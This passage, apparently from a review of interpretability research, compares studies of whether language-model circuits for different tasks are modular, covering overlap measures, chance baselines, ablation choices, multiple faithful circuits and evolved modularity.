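| Han and colleagues | MLP neuron | 0.1% | From an altered prompt | 24–123 billion | Related and unrelated |
| Li and Subramani, components | Attention head or MLP block | About 10% | Zero | 2–4 billion | Mostly unrelated |
| Li and Subramani, neurons | MLP neuron | About 1% in Gemma 2 2B | Zero | 2–4 billion | Mostly unrelated |
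| Hanna and colleagues | Connection between components | All but 0.7% to 3% | From an altered prompt | 2–8 billion | Related and unrelated |
| Kisako and colleagues | Connection between components | All but 2.5% or 5% | From an altered prompt | 1.7–8 billion | Related and unrelated |
| Arora and colleagues | MLP neuron | All but a few hundred neurons | Average | 8 billion | Versions of one task |

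### Removing a circuit or keeping only the circuit

Han et al. and Li & Subramani removed one task's circuit and checked which other tasks failed. Hanna et al. and Kisako et al. instead kept one task's circuit, ablated everything else, and checked whether the model could still do another task.

These tests can disagree about the same network. Suppose addition needs parts 1 to 10, while recalling capitals needs parts 1 to 9 and part 11, and each task fails if any of its parts is missing. Removing the addition circuit stops both tasks because they share parts 1 to 9, so the circuit does not look specific to addition. Keeping only the addition circuit stops the model from recalling capitals because part 11 is missing, so the two circuits look separate, even though they share 9 of their 11 parts, a Jaccard overlap of 82%.

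The choice of comparison task can also reverse the result. Suppose ablating some neurons lowers scores by 30 points on both addition and subtraction but has no effect on capitals. The specificity gap for addition is then zero with subtraction as the comparison task and 30 points with capitals. Li and Subramani's six tasks include only one closely related pair, the two sets of science questions, so their gap mostly compares unrelated abilities. Han and colleagues compared the damage to other tasks in the same domain with the damage to tasks in other domains, and never tested neurons on the task used to select them. In their design, a loss on subtraction would count in favour of a module.

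Some of Han and colleagues' related tasks are near-duplicates. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks cover four types of calculation, each written once in symbols and once in words. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun matches a word such as "this" or "these". Such tasks probably raise the average overlap within a domain, so a more varied set might make the domains look less unified.

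### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two sets of units chosen at random will share some members. If each set holds a fraction p of a network's N units, a given unit belongs to both with probability p². The sets therefore share about p²N units and together contain about 2pN − p²N, which gives an expected Jaccard overlap of about

p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p).

If two sets of units are chosen independently at random, their expected overlap, measured as intersection over union, is about 5.3% when each set holds 10% of the units and 0.05% when each holds 0.1%. For sets that hold fractions p and q of the units, it is about pq / (p + q − pq).

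Han and colleagues, Li and Subramani, Hanna and colleagues, and Kisako and colleagues all report Jaccard overlap, which the last two call intersection over union. Hanna and colleagues also report recall, the share of one circuit that lies inside another. The two measures can differ greatly when the circuits differ in size. On average, Hanna and colleagues' circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's connections, and their circuit for the colours of objects contained 3.00%. If the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one, its recall would be 100%, but the Jaccard overlap would be 24%.

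The next table compares reported overlaps with the formula.

| Circuits compared | Share of units in each | Expected by chance | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, different domains | 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% |
| Han and colleagues, same domain | 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% |
| Han and colleagues, different domains | 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% |
| Han and colleagues, same domain | 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% |
| Hanna and colleagues, all pairs of tasks | 0.7% to 3% | 0.4% to 1.5% | 11% (median) |
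| Li and Subramani, components, integrated gradients | About 10% | 5.3% | 56% |

Every reported overlap exceeds chance. Even the 3.0% overlap between domains that Han and colleagues describe as largely distinct is 60 times the chance level. However, these ratios are a poor way to compare studies because their maximum depends on the threshold. Two identical sets would overlap at about 2,000 times the chance level with a 0.1% threshold, but only 39 times with a 5% threshold.

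The formula also helps interpret Han and colleagues' results at different thresholds. When they widened the sets from 0.1% to 5% of neurons, the overlap between domains rose by 7.2 points, while the chance level rose by only 2.5. Most of the increase therefore comes from neurons that rank highly in more than one domain, rather than from the larger sets alone.

For components, the formula underestimates the overlap expected by chance, because it assumes that every unit is equally likely to enter a circuit. A typical circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. Two random choices of 24 blocks from 26 would share about 22 and overlap by 86%. A fair control has to draw random circuits with the same mix of components as the real ones.

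Overlap above chance shows that some units rank highly for both tasks, but not that those units do the same thing in each. Suppose each circuit contains 2% of a network's units. Half of each circuit is a core that every task needs, and the other half is unrelated to the parts other tasks use. Any two circuits then share about a third of their combined units, compared with 1% by chance, although the tasks have nothing in common beyond the core.

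Low overlap doesn't prove independence either. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few connections may be very important to several tasks, but a count gives them the same weight as minor ones.

### Grammar, reasoning and knowledge

Hanna and colleagues tested whether language models share a division found in the human brain, where one network of regions responds to both grammar and word meaning but not to mathematics or reasoning about other minds. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues call the first group of abilities formal and the second functional, and suggested that language models might work better if they separated the two in the same way. If models already do, circuits for formal tasks should resemble one another and differ from those for functional tasks.

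The five formal tasks included subject-verb agreement, naming the category roses belong to, and forming the plural of invented words such as "trult". The functional tasks included completing a sentence with the right name, remembering which object is in which box, and recalling capitals. For each task, the researchers scored the connections in five models on 500 examples and kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

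They measured performance as

faithfulness = (c − b) / (m − b),

where m is the intact model's score, b is its score on an altered prompt, and c is its score when only the circuit receives information from the original prompt. For "The keys on the cabinet", the score is the probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular one. Suppose the intact model scores 0.8, and changing "keys" to "key" lowers this to −0.7. A circuit that scores 0.6 has a faithfulness of 1.3/1.5, or 87%. Cross-task faithfulness applies the same formula to a circuit found for a different task.

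The overlaps gave little support for a unified formal network. The median overlap was 0.15 between formal tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. The highest overlap was between recalling a country's capital and recalling which country a capital belongs to (0.43). The name, colour and box tasks overlapped by 0.27 on average, perhaps because all three require keeping track of a situation.

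Functional tasks are given to the models as text, but the need to process English grammar does not explain why their circuits overlap with the formal ones. The functional circuits did not generally contain the formal circuits. The researchers also tested symbolic arithmetic and the repetition of random tokens, neither of which needs grammar, and the circuits for these two tasks overlapped with the formal circuits by 0.09 on average.

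Every circuit contained every MLP block, and most of the connections shared by all circuits ran between these blocks, at all depths. Removing the connections shared by all circuits shrank each circuit by half or more but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so pairs of tasks also share connections that are not common to every task.

Cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. Its median was 0.11 when circuits for formal tasks were tested on other formal tasks and 0.14 when circuits for functional tasks were tested on other functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when circuits were tested on tasks from the other group. When the researchers clustered tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks grouped together, apart from the functional tasks. The division was stronger when they used components or individual output values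 as the units.

Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks share no common region when measured by overlap, but that their circuits perform better on one another's tasks than on functional ones. The second result needs care because a median of 0.11 means that a formal circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task. Larger circuits also tend to do better on other tasks, and a circuit can score well because it leaves out parts that work against the right answer. The researchers used only the 85% threshold and acknowledge that another might change the results.

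The contrast was much stronger among Han and colleagues' neurons, where the overlap between language tasks was about ten times their overlap with other domains. Two of the eight language tasks come from Hanna and colleagues' study, so the difference between the studies may come from the units, the near-duplicates among Han and colleagues' other language tasks, or the larger models.

### The same expression with different instructions

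Kisako and colleagues found different circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and for writing it out in words, so it would be misleading to label both circuits "arithmetic" just because both prompts contain a sum.

The contrast may be partly due to scoring. Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer. A model can produce "two", the first token of "two times one plus three", by converting only the first numeral, but it needs all three numbers to calculate the answer. The experiment may therefore compare calculation with converting a single number rather than with spelling out a whole expression. The researchers tested complete answers only in a preliminary analysis.

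Kisako and colleagues also looked for a mechanism shared by arithmetic and grammar. One task was to choose which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and another was to find the main word of the innermost phrase in "many students study". Both require dividing a string into nested groups, but neither circuit could do the other task. This could mean that grammar and arithmetic use separate grouping mechanisms. However, the circuit for choosing what to calculate first was also an imperfect substitute for the circuit that calculates the answer. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may not calculate by first working out the order of operations, in which case arithmetic would have no grouping mechanism to share with grammar.

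Arithmetic and language circuits stayed broadly separate whether the circuit was defined as the top 2.5% of connections, the top 5%, or the smallest circuit that recovered more than 85% of performance. Finer conclusions depended more on the threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 2.5% of connections for spelling out an expression could also calculate its answer reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues report that the circuit became worse at calculation when they kept only as many connections as spelling required, so the fixed threshold had probably added connections that spelling did not need. A researcher who used only that threshold might have concluded that spelling and calculation share a mechanism.

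### Two meanings of "neuron"

Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with what they call neurons, which are the individual values in the vector that a component adds to the residual stream. The resulting circuits made up a share of the model closer to that of component circuits (about 25%) than to that of connection circuits. Han and colleagues found that 0.1% of neurons can have large effects, but they were counting the hidden neurons inside MLP blocks, so the two findings may not conflict.

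Arora and colleagues explain that the choice of unit matters because the activation function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which makes the network more likely to store information in individual neurons. They call such a set of units a privileged basis. The values in a block's output are not privileged in this way, and each hidden neuron usually affects many of them. If one active neuron adds 0.6 to the first value and 0.8 to the second, a circuit made of output values needs both to capture that neuron's contribution, and in a real model it could need thousands.

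Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of different units on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. In one test they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation, and in the other they replaced the circuit itself. For the same quality, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output values.

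Sparse autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when the researchers ranked units with integrated gradients, but ranking them with relevance patching closed the gap. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. This total counts a neuron twice if it appears at two token positions, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. The advantage of hidden neurons over output values also appeared in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

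The gain from relevance patching shows that the scoring method matters as well as the unit. Li and Subramani found that component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 when one came from integrated gradients and the other from relevance patching. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 when both came from integrated gradients, so changing the scoring method altered a circuit more than changing the task did.

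A finer unit can also reveal steps within a task. Arora and colleagues traced how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's first choice of answer. A whole MLP block could contain neurons from several of these groups, so ablating the block would mix their effects.

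These results make hidden neurons a better starting point than output values for studying modularity. They also weaken Jamaa and colleagues' negative result on reasoning units, which came from ablating output values. However, the agreement circuit may not be specific to agreement, even though it is small, because the experiment did not test whether its 200 neurons also matter for arithmetic or recalling facts.

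### Which disagreements remain when designs match

Li and Subramani come closest to a matched comparison of components and neurons. They used the same models, tasks, scoring methods and ablation for both, and only the neuron circuits were clearly specific. The main conflict between their component results and Han and colleagues' results therefore largely disappears when both studies use neurons. The replacement values do not explain the difference between components and neurons, since Li and Subramani also found it with mean ablation. Specific neuron circuits do not seem to require large models either, because Li and Subramani found them in models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

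The two kinds of circuit in that comparison still differ in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the average neuron circuit contained about 1% of the neurons, while a typical component circuit contained more than 90%, because it included almost all the MLP blocks. Ablating the component circuit therefore removes nearly a hundred times as many neurons, which could harm every task regardless of how the functions are arranged.

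Some disagreements would remain even if the studies used the same units. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all prompts, so a neuron could qualify by having a large effect on only some of them. Li and Subramani required a neuron to recur in at least half of the prompts, and few did. It is unclear how much of a task the specific neurons found by either method explain. Hanna and colleagues' two measures also give conflicting results for the same circuits in the same models, so using the same study design would not resolve that conflict.

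A matched experiment would use one set of tasks that become steadily less similar, such as addition in numerals, addition in words, subtraction, logic and grammar. Researchers would run all of them on models from 2 billion to over 100 billion parameters, with at least two scoring methods. They would test each circuit by removing it and by keeping only that circuit. As controls, they would estimate chance overlap from random sets with the same mix of components and the same distribution over layers.

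The most important change would be to match ablations by how much they damage the target task, not by the percentage of units ablated. Researchers would ablate more and more MLP blocks until addition lost half of its accuracy above chance, do the same with neurons, and then compare the losses on the other tasks. If ablating the blocks also halved performance on grammar but ablating the neurons barely affected it, a whole block would be too coarse a unit to separate the two abilities. If both ablations harmed grammar equally, the specificity found in smaller sets of neurons would not extend to all the neurons that addition needs.

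## Whether a function has one circuit with definite boundaries

Even with matched damage, a researcher would still need a list of the parts of the network that belong to addition. Saying that two tasks' circuits overlap by 11% assumes that each task has one circuit and that every part of the network is either inside or outside it, which may not be true of transformers.

### How a researcher's choices set the boundary

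A transformer has no built-in boundaries between functions, because each component can influence every later one. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, with about 32,500 edges between them if researchers count each head's inputs separately. The effects of these edges on a task range from large to tiny, and the researcher decides how small an effect to ignore.

Suppose a network has eight parts, with these invented scores for their importance to two tasks.

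| Part | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Capitals | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The circuits and their overlap depend on the lowest score that counts.

| Cut-off | Addition circuit | Capitals circuit | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A, B | F, G | 0% |
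| 0.40 | A, B, C | C, F, G | 20% |
| 0.30 | A, B, C, D, E | B, C, E, F, G | 43% |
| 0.09 | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B, C, E, F, G | 71% |

The same network looks perfectly modular in the first row and mostly shared in the last. Placing the cut-off where the scores drop most sharply still leaves the choice uncertain. For both tasks, the largest drop comes after the second-highest score, and cutting there gives an overlap of 0%. But a drop almost as large comes after the fifth, and cutting there gives 43%. Li and Subramani's task circuits depend on two such cut-offs, one within each prompt and one across prompts.

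A circuit's boundary also depends on the ablation method. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested ACDC on indirect object identification, a name-completion task. ACDC goes through a model's edges one at a time and removes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. With the same threshold, the circuits averaged 353 edges when ACDC replaced the removed edges' values with values from an altered prompt, and 2,195 when it replaced them with zeros.

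ACDC's results also depend on the order in which it tests the attention heads within a layer, which is arbitrary because the heads work in parallel. When Chen and colleagues varied the order, using values from altered prompts, only 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. Attribution patching has no such order, but its circuits changed when the researchers replaced only the names in the prompts.

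The circuit found also depends on the dataset. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on pairs of tasks from a set that includes addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on an equal mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, while a circuit found on either task alone was not. The discovery method returns one circuit for any set of prompts, so it cannot show whether the prompts contain one task or two.

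In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) trace part of the instability to the scores used to measure each component's causal effect. Even when measured exactly, a component's effect varies greatly from one input to another, and fast approximations such as attribution patching add further error. Small changes in the data or settings can then produce very different circuits.

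### Two sheaves that share 4% of their edges

An uncertain boundary would matter less if every method found the same central parts and their results differed only in minor ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by searching for different solutions to the same task.

They looked for sheaves, which must meet a stricter standard than circuits. When researchers test a circuit, they often fill the rest of the network with averages or with activations from altered prompts. These replacements can still carry useful information, such as the fact that the sentence mentions two people. A sheaf has to perform the task by itself, with every edge outside it set to zero.

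Their search builds on an existing method called DiscoGP. It gives each edge an adjustable score that determines whether the edge is on or off, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training adjusts the scores so that the selected edges perform the task, the remaining edges fail at it, and the selection stays small. After finding one sheaf, Chen and colleagues ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

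overlap penalty = (1/N) × sum of σ(l) over the edges of the first sheaf.

N is the number of edges in the model, l is an edge's score in the new search, and σ converts that score to a number between 0 and 1. If a model has 100 edges and its first sheaf contains four of them, the penalty is 0.036 when σ(l) is 0.9 for each of the four, and 0.004 when it is 0.1 for each.

In GPT-2 Small, this produced two sheaves for indirect object identification, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%.

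The researchers found similar pairs for a task about Python code and several grammar tasks. These pairs overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every sheaf was at least 91% accurate. Part of this separation comes from the penalty. Without it, the results of two searches that differed only in random starting point overlapped by 18.5% for indirect object identification and by 20% to 26% for the other tasks.

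The two sheaves differ much less in their components. They share 64.2% of the components that appear in either, mainly because each contains about 70% of all the components in the model. They therefore send information along different routes through many of the same heads and MLP blocks.

### Twenty sheaves and three edges

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times for each task. For indirect object identification with the penalty, the sheaves averaged 99.6% accuracy and 929 edges. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 of these appeared in all 20 sheaves.

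That number can understate how much the searches agree, because it leaves out any edge that even one search misses. An edge that each search had a 90% chance of including would have only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. The searches clearly agree about a few edges, though, since 20 random sets of this size would almost never share even one.

These 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy, and an exhaustive search among them found three that together gave 86.7%. The three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to one attention head in the eleventh of the model's 12 layers, then to the output.

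Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that none of the three edges in the chain is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

When Chen and colleagues forbade all three edges during the search, they could not find a sheaf with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. They did find accurate sheaves after separating prompts in which the repeated name comes first, as in "Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to", from those in which it comes second. They conclude that the three edges look essential only because the task combines these two kinds of prompt.

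But dividing the task also makes it easier. If the repeated name always comes first, the answer is always the second name, so a sheaf could succeed by using the order of the names without detecting that one of them occurs twice. The sheaves that avoid the three edges may therefore solve a different problem.

### How superposition could produce many circuits

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits in a large network. They treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to the model's output scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. Under superposition, many edges contribute to a limited set of directions, so different combinations of edges can add up to nearly the same total.

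A small example shows why some of these combinations must differ substantially. A network with 20 edges has 15,504 possible circuits of five edges. If their effects fall into ten distinguishable outcomes, at least one outcome must contain 1,551 or more circuits. Any given circuit has only 1,125 others that share three or more of its edges. At least two circuits with the same outcome must therefore share no more than two edges, or at most 25% of their combined edges. If the right answer also leads by a wide enough margin, the small difference between the two circuits' effects will not change the answer.

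The proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that both circuits stay close to the full model, because two circuits can have the same effect and both be wrong. It also assumes that contributions add up linearly. This is a reasonable approximation for small changes, but a sheaf removes about 96% of the edges, which is a large change.

The counting step is also weaker for a realistic dataset. In the proof, GPT-2 Small has 156 removable edges, one for each head and MLP block, so it has at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits, or about 10⁴⁷. If researchers record one score per prompt and can distinguish ten values, 47 prompts allow 10⁴⁷ outcomes. With more prompts, there can be more outcomes than circuits, so counting alone no longer guarantees a match. Matches may still be common, since scores on similar prompts tend to rise and fall together. The argument explains how a model could have many faithful circuits,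 but it doesn't prove that a real model must have them.

### Whether the intact model uses them

A subgraph may be able to perform a task even if the intact model doesn't use it for that task. The search for a sheaf resembles training because it adjusts thousands of switches until the remaining network gives the right answers. It could build a solution from edges that normally do something else.

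The three-edge chain may be such a case. It supplies the attention head with the content to copy but no information about where to attend, so the positions the head attends to can't depend on the text. This rules out the usual method, in which heads detect the repeated name and attend to the other one. A cruder method could still work. For example, if the head lowers the score of every name it copies, the name that occurs twice will lose more.

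The two large sheaves also do not seem to be independent mechanisms. Removing the first sheaf leaves 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second sheaf works only when the rest of the network is inactive. The damage caused by removing just three edges makes the first explanation plausible. If it is correct, the 4.1% overlap would understate how much the sheaves have in common.

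Researchers had already found redundancy in this task in 2022, when they traced the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Backup heads did little until the researchers ablated the main heads that copy the name, and then took over much of the main heads' work. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described the same kind of compensation more generally, with later layers making up for the loss of an earlier one.

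Backup heads and coexisting circuits would behave differently in an undamaged model. Suppose a main head raises the right name's lead by 3 units and a backup raises it by 0.2, but the backup's contribution grows to 2.5 when a researcher ablates the main head. The undamaged model then relies on one head. If two heads each contribute 2 units in the undamaged model, it relies on both. The model still gives the right answer after a single ablation in either case, so only measurements on the undamaged model can distinguish the two.

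Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves coexist and are active during normal operation. But they measure a sheaf's accuracy with most of the network switched off, which does not show how much that sheaf contributes in the intact model. A better test would leave the model intact, give one sheaf's edges the values they have for a prompt with different names, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Researchers could also run the same search on a network that never learned the task. If the search found accurate sheaves there too, it would be creating the ability.

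### Different circuits for one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer another interpretation of such results in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They argue that a discovery method can return many different circuits even when the model performs the task in only one way. Jingcheng Niu co-wrote both papers.

Their main task was copying. The model receives five random words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occurred in the model's training data. They tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In each model, they used ACDC to find three circuits for each band and three for a control set that mixed the bands, for a total of 75 circuits across the five models.

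At first, the circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. Circuits for rarer words were larger in four of the five models, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers started with only the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the edges found for only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved on that condition and on the others.

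| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own condition, points | Gain on other conditions, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 79.5% | 76.3% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160 million | 58.9% | 55.7% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410 million | 44.6% | 43.0% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1 billion | 47.8% | 46.5% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 38.5% | 36.6% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The supposedly specialised edges helped almost as much with other words as with their own. They were also unstable, since 87% to 93% of them appeared in only one of three searches for the same condition. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, because the circuits differ in structure without a corresponding difference in what they do.

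They also tested the intact models by taking the residual stream at the last position of a prompt with words from one band and inserting it into a prompt with words from another. In the four larger models, the answer followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. This shows that the models represent answers in the same form for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence that they compute the answers in the same way, because the insertion worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer.

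These methods might be unable to detect real specialisation, so the researchers built a case where they knew it existed. They trained small transformers either to copy a token from the prompt or to recall an answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, ablating the later attention heads impaired only copying and ablating the later MLP blocks impaired only recall, a double dissociation.

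In those six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%, compared with 14% expected from their sizes alone. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The methods can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small networks trained to have them. When the main comparison was repeated with subject-verb agreement, edges found for one band again worked about as well for the others.

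Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits for one task may differ: the search may be unstable, several small subgraphs may work equally well, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Their experiments support the first two explanations, but they could not establish the third. Chen and colleagues' strongest claim is a version of the third, but they did not test whether their sheaves carry interchangeable information in the intact model.

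There was little reason to expect a different copying method for rare words, so the copying experiment shows only that circuits can differ in structure without using different methods. It doesn't show that this is usual. The experiment also treated each edge as a whole across all token positions and all the features it carries, so it could have missed specialisation within an edge.

### All the explanations of a small network

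Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested every subnetwork of a tiny network, which nobody can do for a language model. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that performed the task perfectly.

They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. XOR can be computed in several ways. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, then combine the results. Another is to check separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A". The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

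Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate recipes and looking for neurons that carried their intermediate results. They found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both recipes. In each match, changing the neurons always had the effect the recipe predicted.

When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they examined only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits.

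Some of these explanations differ only slightly. A working circuit may still work with an unnecessary neuron added, and the method counts both versions. Preferring smaller circuits would remove many duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that it did not single out one explanation.

Networks trained on up to four logic gates at once had fewer explanations for their behaviour, possibly because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so they might be less ambiguous than a network trained only on XOR. But they are also far larger, and the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

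Méloux and colleagues question whether explanations need to be unique. For a developer who wants to predict or control a model, any explanation that makes correct predictions may be enough. Modularity is a harder case, because whether two functions use separate parts depends on where each function is, and equally good explanations can place the same function in different parts.

### Tests, causal abstraction and graded circuits

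Statistical tests can at least reject poor circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies two such tests to published circuits. An independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is still related to the intact model's, which would mean the circuit was missing something. A minimality test removes each edge in turn and checks whether the effect is larger than expected from an unnecessary edge.

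The circuit for induction, a form of sequence copying, was the only circuit from an ordinary trained model to pass both tests. The circuit for indirect object identification contained a few removable edges, and fewer than half of the edges in a circuit for Python documentation had a significant effect. Passing both tests does not show that a circuit is unique, because a different circuit might also pass them.

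Repeating the search helps separate stable edges from accidental ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches on fresh samples of data and keeping only the edges that most of them select. They also recommend testing only the selected edges, whereas many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, including edges that the search rejected. In the copying task, this more lenient test raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, so a very incomplete circuit could look almost faithful.

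Causal abstraction focuses on what the edges compute rather than on the edges themselves. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and states which parts of the network carry each of its variables. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by adding the first two, then adding the third. For 2 + 3 + 4, the intermediate result is 5. The researcher replaces the activations that supposedly carry this result with those from 6 + 1 + 5, where it is 7. If the proposal is right, the model should now answer 7 + 4 = 11.

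This test is more informative than ablation. Geiger and colleagues point out that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept but not how. The share of an algorithm's predictions that come true measures how well it describes the network. Two circuits with few edges in common would count as the same mechanism if they carried the same variables with the same effects.

It does not guarantee a unique answer, though, since the 159 matches in the XOR network all passed a test of this kind. Méloux and colleagues note that this test applies only part of the theory of causal abstraction. The full theory requires an explanation to account for every state of the network unless there is a causal reason to leave something out, and they suggest that this stricter requirement could eliminate some of the competing explanations.

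*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) removes the cut-off by giving every edge a number instead of placing it inside or outside the circuit. The paper calls the result a soft circuit. Researchers can compare two soft circuits directly. In the eight-part example, one simple measure adds up the smaller of each part's two scores and divides the total by the sum of the larger ones:

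graded overlap = 1.50 / 4.40 = 34%.

This gives one overlap instead of four ranging from 0% to 71%. That overlap still depends on the dataset, the scoring method and the ablation, and a backup part that is inactive in the intact model would score close to zero.

### What this means for measuring modularity

If a task has several faithful circuits, its overlap with another task can depend on which ones a search returns. Suppose task 1 can run on either {A, B} or {C, D}, and task 2 on either {A, B} or {E, F}. The overlap is 100% if the search returns {A, B} for both tasks and 0% otherwise. Both figures are correct for the circuits compared, but neither alone describes the network.

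Overlap between tasks therefore needs a baseline from repeated searches on the same task. In GPT-2 Small, two searches for indirect object identification overlapped by only 18.5% even without a penalty. With the same method, a 15% overlap between circuits for two different tasks would be little evidence that the tasks use separate mechanisms. Many reported overlaps between tasks lack such a baseline, including Hanna and colleagues' median of 11%, though their method differs from Chen and colleagues' and may give more stable circuits.

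Scores based on ablation avoid part of this problem because they measure damage to the intact model. Han and colleagues found that disabling language neurons hardly affects reasoning, and this result holds even if those neurons are not the only possible language circuit. But redundancy can still hide a separation, because task 1 could continue on {C, D} after a researcher ablates {A, B}. Yavuz found non-overlapping sets of neurons that can each flip the same answer, which creates a similar difficulty.

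A more reliable score would combine several measurements. Researchers could extract each task's circuit several times, plot the overlap across a range of cut-offs, and test every circuit on both tasks. If two functions are separate, circuits should be interchangeable within a task but not between tasks, as in the small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two rules. If the circuits differ but work equally well for both tasks, the differences are due more to the search than to the network.

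## Whether training for separate parts produces separate functions

In an ordinary network, a researcher who finds no modules can't tell whether the network has none or the search missed them. Some researchers avoid this problem by dividing the network into parts themselves. They limit the connections between groups of neurons, or penalise those connections during training, and then test whether each group has taken on its own function, as the structural view predicts.

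### Changing goals

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon ran an early experiment of this kind in 2005 to find out why living things are so modular when networks that evolve in computer simulations usually are not. In such a simulation, the best networks of each generation leave copies with small random changes. The task was to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right sides of an artificial retina four pixels wide and two high.

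When the goal stayed fixed, the networks solved the task without dividing it up. Kashtan and Alon then alternated between two goals, "left and right" and "left or right", and reported that the networks evolved two modules, one for each side, and a small final part that combined their outputs. When the goal changed, only the final part had to change.

*Introduction - what is modularity, and why should we care?* (2022), by AI Safety Camp researchers who later proposed an information-based measure of modularity, explains why modularity helps when goals change. In a tangled network, a new goal may require changes to nearly every parameter. If one module with a tenth of the parameters handles everything that differs between the goals, evolution has only a tenth as many dimensions to search. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues derived a similar effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically,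 in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009).

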